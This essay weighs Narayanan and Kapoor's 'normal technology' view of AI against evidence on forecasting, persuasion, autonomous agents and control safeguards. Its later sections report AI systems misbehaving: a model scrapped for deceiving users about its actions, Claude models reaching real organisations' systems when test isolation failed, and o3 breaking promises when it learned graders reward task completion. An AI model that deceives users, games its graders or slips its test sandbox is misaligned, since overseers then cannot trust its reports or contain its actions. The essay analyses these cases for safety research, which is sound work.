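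In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. A test of whether the superforecasters were really more accurate gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. None of these is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the data can't rule out that each system is as accurate as the superforecasters, but they don't establish that it is. The institute says the data fit parity better than an AI lead.

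ForecastBench has two kinds of question, dataset and market. A computer generates the dataset questions from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. AI has an obvious advantage on these, because answering them well depends on looking up a lot of data. The market questions come from forecasting platforms and more often concern one-off events, so they are closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that in April 2026 the superforecasters still led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on these questions too.

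Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the result. But in *Not So Fast*, it reasonably objects to the human baseline because the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and AI systems have been answering different questions ever since. The institute adjusts the scores for the difficulty of the questions, but it acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time. Superforecasters whom Good Judgment surveyed for *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also objected that the benchmark tests new AI systems every two weeks, so one will probably pass the human mark by luck sooner or later.

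Even the market questions on ForecastBench show less about forecasting skill than they seem to, because forecasters see the current market price, which is itself a forecast, and can match the market by copying it. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 and, after allowing for that many comparisons, found none that had beaten the price. The two that came closest were a Cassi system and the superforecasters' median.

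This is some of the best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's position, because we would expect it if the market price were already close to the floor. But there is anecdotal evidence against it. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), Alexander recounts meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander attributes such profits partly to diligence. An AI can search hundreds of small markets every week for mispriced bets, while a person needs hours to examine a few.

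### Live tournaments

Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which both sides forecast the same questions at the same time. Ten professional forecasters, the "Pros", compete against the ten AI systems, or "bots", that did best on a separate set of questions. The bots can't see the Pros' answers. Metaculus takes the median of each team's forecasts on yes/no questions and combines the other forecasts in similar ways. The table shows the bot team's average score per question, where zero would be a tie, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

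| Tournament | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On a yes/no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome divided by the Pro team's. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −1.25 means they typically gave it about 1% less.

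The spring contest had 99 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, according to Metaculus. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. If results keep varying this much between questions, Metaculus would need about 1,300 questions to reduce the margin of error to one point. A small lead for either side could go undetected for years.

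The best individual forecasters are still human, but the number of Pros who scored higher than every bot fell from nine of the ten in the spring to four by the summer.

In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete individually on about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026 and Preseen's AI came third. On 20 August, with the summer cup still under way, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. With so few questions, the results depend heavily on luck, and de Neufville compares them to exhibition matches.

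None of these contests exactly matches the prediction. Metaculus also asks about Tesla's deliveries and OpenAI's plans to sell shares, so humans could lead in geopolitics even with an overall tie. In July, Alexander guessed that bots were very slightly better at finance and people very slightly better at everything else. However, de Neufville says top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. If the Pros did so too, AI would do better against a team with only simple tools than the tie suggests.

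By November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) said that AI equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, but made an exception for conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. The Forecasting Research Institute had found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on these, and experts told Alexander that it probably still trailed the top superforecasters. Governments need conditional forecasts most, because they want to know what will happen if they adopt a policy. These forecasts are also the hardest to score, because the condition often never comes true.

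As of December 2026, the forecasting prediction has barely survived, because AI has matched trained people but not clearly passed them. The bots improved by about 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, which makes it hard to believe that they will stop at this level, but they would if they have reached the floor that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The change from spring to summer was too small to show which is happening.

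To refute the prediction, AI would have to beat a trained team repeatedly on live geopolitical questions, by a margin larger than chance and better calibration could explain. The team should have polls, spreadsheets and simple statistical tools, but no AI forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026, which would at least solve the problem of the old baseline.

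Alexander calls the prediction a great test case and expects a decisive answer by about mid-2028. If AI levels off near the best humans at forecasting, he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research. That seems too generous to them, because randomness limits how well anyone can forecast an election but doesn't limit mathematical proof, and AI has already solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations. A plateau in forecasting might only reflect the randomness of elections and wars, and have no bearing on other kinds of work.

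### Persuasion at a price

Irreducible error is an awkward explanation for a limit on persuasion. The randomness of an event limits how accurate any forecaster can be, and anyone who knows the probabilities can calculate that limit. The limit on persuasion depends on how firmly the listener resists, which nobody knows how to calculate. Alexander asks whether someone who had only seen their native village could have predicted people as charismatic as Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan. His examples show how widely persuasive ability varies, but buying a phone or voting for a president is seldom plainly against a person's interests. Fraudsters who talk people out of their savings would be better examples.

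Narayanan and Kapoor limit their prediction to persuading people to act against their self-interest, because people have little to lose in most tests of AI persuasion. One study they discuss, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, measured how well language models could change people's minds. Some of its tests only checked whether participants believed a claim at the end. In others, the AI tried to persuade them to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do willingly. Neither kind of test shows whether an AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous, and the researchers said they had not designed the study as a social science experiment.

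Three experiments published in 2025 also measured opinions:

- Salvi and colleagues, in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some personal details about its opponent and one side was more persuasive than the other, GPT-4 was the more persuasive one 64% of the time.
- Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Extra training in persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.
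- Lin and colleagues, in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, had 2,306 Americans talk to a model that supported one of the presidential candidates of 2024. The model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the effect was about 10 points.

These effects are large enough to matter in a close election. But people lose nothing by changing their answer on a survey, so the experiments don't test the prediction.

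Another experiment from 2025 comes much closer. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues studied 1,242 Americans in an online quiz that paid for correct answers. During the quiz, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. Arguments for wrong answers lowered participants' accuracy by about 15 percentage points when they came from Claude and about 8 when they came from a person. Participants who believed Claude's wrong answers earned less money.

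A defender of the prediction can point out that the sums were small and that the human persuaders, although paid for success, were untrained participants. It would be less convincing to object that the people being persuaded thought they were helping themselves, because most victims of fraud think so too, and if deception doesn't count, the prediction excludes the cases people worry about most.

The persuasion prediction is therefore largely untested, and the nearest evidence goes against it. A better experiment would compare AI with experienced salespeople or negotiators while gradually raising the amount of money at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would gain good support if the AI's advantage disappeared as the stakes rose, but would be in serious doubt if the advantage persisted with a week's wages at stake. No ethics committee would allow researchers to go much further, so evidence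 about whether AI can persuade people to risk their life savings will have to come from records of real fraud.

Those records will be hard to interpret, because an AI can do more harm than a human fraudster without being more persuasive in any one conversation. It can talk to thousands of people at once and continue each conversation for months. Narayanan and Kapoor treat limited patience as a minor human weakness, but patience is much of the skill in swindles that depend on gaining a victim's trust over months.

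Both predictions matter to Narayanan and Kapoor because they think AI will be much easier to control if the concern about superhuman persuasion proves unfounded. The persuasion prediction covers only part of that concern, because an AI could gain a great deal of influence without being better than people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. In *AI 2027*, officials trust an AI's excellent advice and believe, often correctly, that they are serving their own interests. Good forecasts could build the same kind of trust. Alexander expects savvy institutions to hand some of their strategic thinking to AI forecasters, though he doubts that politicians will listen to them much.

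## AI as a tool, an agent or a species

An institution that relies on an AI forecaster can think of it as an instrument, like a barometer, or as something closer to an adviser. People who fear superintelligence often picture AI as something like a new species that could displace humanity. These views make different assumptions about goals, autonomy and responsibility.

| | Tool | Agent | Species |
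|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | The user supplies one for each task | Someone assigns them, sometimes for months | The system has its own |
| Autonomy | The user decides what happens next | The system chooses its steps within limits | The system acts for itself, and people may be unable to stop it |
| Who is responsible | The user, the deployer or the maker | Whoever delegated the work, and the maker | The system itself, or nobody |

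An AI system can be both a tool and an agent. A driverless taxi is an agent because it chooses every turn, but it is also a tool because its owner decides where it may drive and can take it out of service. People who argue about whether AI is a tool are therefore sometimes answering different questions, with one side considering whether AI makes decisions and the other whether people control it. The historian Yuval Harari says that "AI is not a tool, it is an agent", because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Anoush Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, calls this view erroneous but increasingly dominant. Harari is right that AI systems make decisions, but his suggestion that they could take power away from people needs a further argument, because a system like the taxi can make decisions while its owner stays in control.

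### A tool that acts

Narayanan and Kapoor use "tool" for something that people control, even if it acts by itself. Self-driving cars are among the main examples in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They think designers and deployers choose how much autonomy a system gets, and can choose differently for each task. A haulage firm could let AI drive on the motorway while a person still inspects the truck, secures the load and talks to customers. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that companies will always be tempted to have AI do larger jobs from end to end, but they expect the safety risks to discourage companies from giving up too much control.

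The species picture treats AI itself as the enemy. Narayanan and Kapoor write that defence against a superintelligence would require humanity "to unite against a common enemy, so to speak", but they worry more about people using AI against one another. The species picture also assumes that AI and people are rivals without explaining why. Animals compete because they need the same food and territory, and because they descend from animals that competed successfully. An AI system has no such ancestry, and whether it competes with people depends on how they train and use it.

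People who expect superintelligence argue that AI systems could become rivals to humans because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money and computing power, and hard to achieve once someone has switched the system off. That argument may be right, but it needs its own evidence, and calling AI a species assumes the conclusion. Someone can also reject the view of AI as a tool without seeing it as a species. Oliviahelens finds it "deeply wrong" to see AI as merely a new tool, particularly one that people can control without technical breakthroughs, but the rivals she has in mind are America's human adversaries.

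Narayanan and Kapoor say in a note to the essay that their claim is about AI's place in society. They leave open whether it helps an individual user to think of a particular system as an intern, a co-worker or a tutor. A manager who briefs an agent like a new intern may well get better work from it. But the comparison fails when the work goes wrong, because the manager can't discipline the agent as they would an intern and has to find a person or a company to blame.

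### The dispute over "tool AI"

Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) used "tool" in a narrower sense, for AI that gives advice and never acts on it. It explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then helped to run, did not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that wanted to ensure that the first superhuman AI would have goals compatible with human ones. He thought the institute simply assumed that such an AI would be an agent.

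Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps, for instance, is a tool that scores the possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can ask for another, and the program isn't rewarded for tricking the driver.

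Nearly all software worked this way, so Karnofsky expected advanced AI to do so by default. If programmers could separate the two steps, they could leave out the instruction to act. They could also give a tool more freedom gradually, as experience showed which human checks it no longer needed. Narayanan and Kapoor later described much the same path to autonomy. Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply for the institute, *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, reclassified tool AI as a kind of "planning Oracle". Karnofsky had tried to avoid that comparison, because writers on AI risk usually pictured an oracle as a dangerous agent locked in a box.

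Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that such tools will lose to agents, partly for economic reasons. People want to reach their destination, and directions are only a substitute for that. Keeping a person in the process also slows it down. A high-frequency trading firm that waits for human decisions will lose its profits to faster competitors.

His other reason is that acting helps a system learn. An experiment that can stop as soon as the results are clear often needs a fraction of the subjects a fixed plan would. Similarly, an AI system that chooses its own data and experiments can learn more from the same resources. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool, because an agent can choose to only answer questions. This resembles the argument that a person with AI never does worse than the AI alone. Both conclusions depend on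 knowing when not to act, and Gwern acknowledges that his agent would have to learn this.

Karnofsky lost much of his confidence in tool AI. He announced a new view of the risks from advanced AI in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) and gave his reasons in a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards, and thought it might make a good agent easier to build than a good tool. His plan also relied on people being able to see how a system had reached its conclusions, and modern neural networks made that very hard. He still saw some potential in tools. Eric Drexler later proposed a related idea, in which advanced AI consists of many services with limited tasks.

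Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the economic pressure by arguing that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". Gwern allows for this, since he expects customers to prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about competent agents. The essay responds better to the trading example, arguing that people can keep control without approving each decision. American regulators did introduce circuit breakers that halt trading automatically, but only after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.

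The business argument is also weak where mistakes harm people other than the business owner. The essay itself describes how American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies competed by neglecting safety, because the harm fell on workers and customers, until regulation changed that. An AI agent that sends thousands of unwanted messages may likewise bother the people who receive them without causing its owner any trouble.

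### Assistants with passwords

In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, agents that keep working after the user closes ChatGPT. At first individuals had to pay at least $100 a month to use them, but in December they reached the cheaper Plus plan (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* calls them assistants that "can take on ongoing responsibilities". A Dot might notice that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's policy and start a refund request once the user approves. According to Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, Dots can sign in to websites through a password manager and will soon have their own email addresses.

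The journalist Casey Newton tested a Dot, OpenAI's paid AI agent for work. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), it turned down a radio programme because of a clash in his diary, answered his bookkeeper's questions, and helped complete an insurance form by finding his lease and searching city websites. Meta's rival agent, Muse, is free. In CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026), Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts within a month and a half.

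Karnofsky's prediction that advanced AI would stay in "tool mode" has failed, and Gwern was right that the market would move toward agents. A Dot is still partly a tool, since it proposes a purchase and the user decides. But the user no longer has to ask the question. A Dot may decide on its own to look into the price of a television, without being given a task the way a driver gives Google Maps a destination.

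Dots and Muse can still be tools in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, because users can cancel the assignments and the companies can shut down the service. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend this kind of tool. They warn that giving a model extensive access to personal information violates the principle of least privilege and makes the data easier to steal. A personal assistant is of little use without that access, and millions of people have granted it within months. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention the possibility that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could misbehave and destroy data on a catastrophic scale, though they consider such concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident itself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has told reporters to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday".

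Reliability is crucial because these assistants take so many actions. An assistant that takes 50 actions a day and gets 99.9% of them right will still make about 18 mistakes a year, and 10 million such assistants will make about 180 million. A paper co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). Some evidence suggests that companies respond to unreliability. The day before it launched Dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done. Dots run on the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Competition works against such caution, though, and *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presents the December expansion as part of a contest with Meta.

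The table's last row is also harder to apply to these products than to a hammer. Meta plans to pay for Muse by taking a share of transactions, so the company earns more when users buy more. An agent that searches for a sofa for a user may therefore serve two parties with different interests. This problem is familiar from salespeople and brokers who work on commission, and the thesis applies well to it, because a regulator could require disclosure without deciding whether Muse has goals of its own.

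Large teams of agents also challenge the view of AI as a tool, because they can work for days on something no supervisor could follow. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher spent 11 days writing the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A proof checker verified the result, but a company that let the same team run its marketing for 11 days would have no such check. Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of "AI organizations" that a developer runs alongside ordinary ones, and would rather see agents join existing organisations. They think separate AI organisations could give AI systems the autonomy and resources that make them powerful.

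### What would make a system more than a tool?

Whether an AI system is more than a tool depends on whether it drops a goal when the user tells it to, not on how long it keeps the goal. A thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature for years, and a Dot that watches an internet bill differs from it mainly in having more ways to reach its goal.

Resistance to correction is a better criterion. A jammed accelerator also makes a car do what the driver doesn't want, but it does not work around the brake. Engineers can test an agent for such resistance by changing its instructions halfway through a task, or by starting to shut it down, and checking whether it evades either. If it does so consistently and they cannot train the behaviour away, it is no longer a tool in the essay's sense, and there would be evidence for the rivalry that the species picture assumes.

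A system could also stop being a tool without resisting anyone, if nobody directed it. OpenAI suggests that a Dot could help set up a small business and then keep looking for customers as the business grows. If the owner forgot about the agent or died, it might keep writing to strangers for months, using its own email address and a paid-up subscription, without anyone wanting it to or trying to stop it. This wouldn't require superintelligence, and the remedy could be an ordinary rule that every agent must have a named owner who regularly renews its permissions.

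### AI as a social technology

A tool can have effects that nobody controls, even when each user is in control of it. Gwern points out that Google Maps changes the traffic it reports on because so many drivers follow its directions. He mentions Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down because each driver takes the route that looks fastest. The whole city may be worse off, even though every driver still controls the app and the app has no aims.

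*Understanding AI as a social technology*, by the political scientist Henry Farrell (2025), gives an account that fits such cases. He developed it with the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans, and he and Shalizi returned to it in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay of May 2026. They compare large language models with markets and bureaucracies, which process more information than any person could. In a market, a baker needs to know the price of flour but nothing about the harvest. A bureaucracy reduces people's circumstances to the categories on a form. A language model similarly condenses culture, turning an enormous quantity of human writing into something people can use. Farrell takes this way of describing markets and bureaucracies from Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer.

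A market can ruin a town even though it has no plan and nobody wields it as a tool. Farrell says that such systems have drives and tendencies but no agenda, and that people have lived among them for centuries. He and Shalizi call them "shoggoths", after the monstrous servants in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that rebelled against their masters. AI engineers had already borrowed the name for language models.

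This position shares the thesis's doubts about a sudden takeover and its expectation of slow change, but it explains the slowness differently. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise the time that people and organisations need to learn and reorganise, while Farrell emphasises political struggle over which changes should happen and who should benefit. He also thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor, as computer scientists, have few specific arguments about AI's social consequences. He wants social scientists to supply them, though he admits that his own field is nowhere near ready to do so.

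Farrell's picture explains better than the tool picture how harmless individual uses can add up to a harmful result. If millions of agents claimed every available refund, for example, shops might stop matching their competitors' prices. His picture is less helpful about what a particular agent might do. Markets don't take actions like logging in to someone's bank account, so comparing AI with them gives an engineer little guidance on whether to let an agent do so.

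### Authority and welfare

Whether people see AI as a tool, an agent or a species matters most when they decide how much authority to give it. On 25 November 2026, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang both supported keeping humans in charge. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

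Suppose a housing ministry follows an AI system's recommendations on who gets a flat. In the tool picture, the ministry has bought software, and the minister answers for every decision. In the agent picture, it has delegated a task, so the main questions are what limits it has set and how it can take the task back. In the species picture, it has taken the first step in transferring power to AI.

Amodei's distinction is useful and belongs to the agent picture, but the ministry falls between his two cases because allocating flats is both a task and part of governing. The tool picture is right to hold the minister responsible, but it can obscure a change in who is really deciding. If officials have accepted every recommendation for five years and no longer know how to make the decisions themselves, the ministry cannot easily stop using the tool.

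The pictures also affect how people may treat AI. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026) explains that the ban applies only in extreme cases and that Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. By December he was calling the protection of model welfare "very dangerous". In TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake*, he argued that models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

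Whether people can control AI is a separate question from whether they owe it any duties, so calling it a tool does not settle this dispute in Suleyman's favour. Farmers used horses as tools for thousands of years and kept them largely under control, but could still be cruel to them. Suleyman's warning about control also does not depend on his view of consciousness, because a model that had learned to protect itself could be dangerous whether or not it felt anything. The warning concerns what developers teach their models, while Anthropic's ban applies to customers' behaviour, so a company could forbid cruelty as a precaution and still train its models to accept correction and shutdown.

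## Misalignment as an engineering problem

A company that trains its models to accept correction and shutdown still has to check whether the training worked and limit the damage if it didn't. Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary engineering can do both. They define a misaligned AI system as one that acts against the intent of its developer or user, as distinct from misuse or an accident. Suppose a delivery robot injures a cyclist. If its owner sent it to ram her, that is misuse. If its brakes failed, it is an accident. If the owner told it to deliver a parcel as fast as possible and it pushed her aside to save time, the robot is misaligned, because it followed a command that left out something the owner cared about.

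Mild misalignment is common, as when a chatbot insults a customer. The dispute is about whether misalignment in much more advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this by far the most speculative risk they discuss, and they argue in four steps:

1. Organisations give an AI system access to important decisions only after it has performed reliably in less important ones.
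2. A system that takes commands too literally, or behaves erratically, fails in the less important work, and its developer redesigns it.
3. A system might instead behave well until it has enough power to do harm, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Developers can test for this before they release a system and while people use it.
4. Safeguards outside the model limit the harm from any failures that remain.

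People who expect superintelligence see deceptive alignment as a serious danger, because a system much cleverer than its testers could pass every test and misbehave later. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but argue that better AI also makes deception easier to detect. They add that developers have an advantage because they can examine a model's internal workings, and that this advantage grows if they invest in methods for doing so.

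### Paperclips and the shopping robot

The best-known thought experiment about misalignment involves an AI system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Because money and power would help it do this, the system takes control of the world's resources and turns them into paperclips, including the resources people need to survive. The system causes this outcome without malfunctioning, although nobody wanted it.

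Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the story depends on dubious assumptions about how organisations adopt technology. They imagine a robot told to "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible". If it took this literally, it might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owner would switch it off and its developer would redesign it long before anyone put such a system in charge of a factory.

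This is a good answer to the fear of a literal-minded machine, but it is weaker against a system that understands what people want and pursues something else. Such a system would obey the traffic laws and pay for the paperclips as long as anyone might switch it off for doing otherwise. It would pass the shopping test and the one after it, so the argument depends entirely on detecting deception and on safeguards outside the model.

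### Safeguards outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor think discussions of control focus too much on two extremes: leaving safety decisions to a well-aligned model and having a person approve everything it does. Many of the tools between these extremes come from safety engineering and computer security. The table applies some of them to an imaginary agent that pays a company's bills.

| Safeguard | What it does | Example |
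|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Puts a system into a safe state when it malfunctions | If the agent loses its connection to the accounts, payments stop |
| Circuit breaker | Halts operations that cross a preset limit | Payments stop when the day's total reaches £50,000 |
| Least privilege | Gives a system only the access its task requires | The agent can pay approved suppliers but cannot add new ones |
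| Redundancy | Duplicates a critical part | A separate program compares the bank details with the contract |
| Monitoring | Watches a system as it runs | An unusual payment alerts an accountant |
| Audit | Examines a system before use or at intervals | Every quarter, someone compares a sample of payments with the goods received |
| Reversibility | Lets people undo an action | Payments wait 24 hours before they leave the account |

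Many of these tools are attractive because they work even when no one knows why an agent misbehaves. A £50,000 limit constrains an agent whether it is confused, hijacked by a criminal or pursuing aims of its own. AI safety research has added ideas such as having language models judge proposed actions, training agents to refer uncertain decisions to people, and using simpler, more reliable AI systems to oversee more capable ones. Alignment remains useful as one of many safeguards.

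The AI Futures Project agrees that control belongs in any safety plan. In its scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to muddle through. But it thinks control without alignment suits only the early stages, when AI is close to human level. It points out that ordinary computer security assumes people can trust their own tools, such as spam filters. An intelligence agency can't assume this about its staff. However good its computer security is, it also has to make sure that its employees aren't working for the enemy. The group thinks people will have to treat very capable AI the same way.

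The comparison supports safeguards as well as alignment, because intelligence agencies can't be certain of anyone's loyalty and so also limit what each officer can see. It does more to weaken the case for using AI to oversee AI, since an overseer that nobody has shown to be trustworthy may not add much protection.

### What independence adds

Engineers combine safeguards because each one misses something. Suppose each of three safeguards misses 10% of dangerous failures. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they all miss the same failures, the second and third safeguards add nothing and the share stays at 10%.

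Real systems usually fall somewhere in between. In every row of the table, each safeguard misses 1,000 of 10,000 failures. Some failures get past every safeguard for a shared reason, and the remaining misses are independent.

| Failures that defeat every safeguard for a shared reason | Total that gets past three safeguards | Total that gets past four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 107 | 101 |
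| 500 | 501 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A shared weakness that affects only 1% of failures makes three safeguards about eleven times worse than if they were independent. Finding that weakness would help far more than adding a fourth safeguard, which would be almost worthless.

Four security incidents at Anthropic had such a weakness. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a test of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that one outside partner had built all four tests. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. The company was therefore relying heavily on the tests'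 isolation, which the same mistake broke in all four cases.

In the subsequent audit, Anthropic used an AI agent to search for records of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and scanned about 141,000 of them. The search found three incidents but missed a set of records. Staff noticed the missing records in August while collecting material for METR, the outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious. The wider search is reassuring, and the discovery shows one benefit of independent review, since preparing for it exposed records that the company's own search had missed.

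### A risk that may be zero

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid's course already determined whether it would hit, so the 2% reflected only the astronomers' uncertainty, which further observations resolved.

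"AI as Normal Technology" argues that most of the uncertainty in a forecast such as a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade comes from decisions nobody has made yet, so more observation will not remove it. The paper groups misalignment with the asteroid instead, because the paperclip story rests on assumptions about AI systems that researchers can investigate.

The AI Futures Project calls this distinction incoherent. Hidden facts, such as whether a leader has already decided to invade a neighbour, could also determine whether a nuclear war happens, and the future of AI depends on many decisions that people have yet to make. The group concludes that the two risks differ only in degree. That seems right, because researchers can discover whether a particular way of training produces deceptive models, but not whether companies will keep using it or what access they will give the resulting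 models.

The AI Futures Project also warns against treating great uncertainty about a danger as if it were certainty that there is none. This objection is more important for policy, because even a risk that may be zero can justify precautions. The project draws a comparison with early March 2020, when the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. Some people extrapolated its growth and expected a pandemic, while others thought that the worst scenarios required too many unproven assumptions. The project likens dismissing speculative risks to the second attitude.

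Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research into AI risks and take precautions that would help whichever worldview is right. They also accept that restrictions to prevent anticipated harms are sometimes warranted.

The asteroid shows that whether to wait should depend on whether the answer will come while there is still time to act, even for someone who distrusts numerical estimates of AI risk. Astronomers could wait because their observations would settle the matter years before 2032. If a spacecraft to deflect the asteroid had needed seven years to build, somebody would have had to start while the chance of impact was still 2%. Nobody knows whether research on misalignment will produce an answer before the systems it concerns arrive, and AI's growing role in AI research leaves less time to wait.

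### When a test is only a test

Narayanan and Kapoor's reliance on testing assumes that a system will behave in use as it did under test. If it does, testing can provide strong evidence of reliability. A system that completes 1,000 randomly chosen tasks without a serious failure probably fails in fewer than about 3 in 1,000 tasks of that kind, because a system with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing them all without one. But if the system can distinguish tests from real work, the result applies only to tests, however many it passes.

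This can happen without the system plotting anything. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated program, assigns the rewards. Narayanan and Kapoor mention an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to circle the same targets for points and never finished the race. They expect agents that maximise a single score over a long period to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. That is plausible for the boat, whose failure is obvious to anyone watching. A model that has learned to work out what its grader rewards is much harder to notice, because it does the right thing whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

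*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to separate the two. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

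| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after learning that graders reward finishing | Broke it after learning that graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so by the later stage the model's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about its grader. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests similarly raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points.

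Højmark and colleagues use "grader" for anything that judges a model, whether it assigns scores in training, runs an evaluation or monitors the model in use. A model that acts to get every grader's approval can get past training, tests and monitoring for the same reason, and extra safeguards that share this weakness add almost no protection. This is a reason to prefer safeguards that don't depend on judging the model's behaviour, such as a spending limit.

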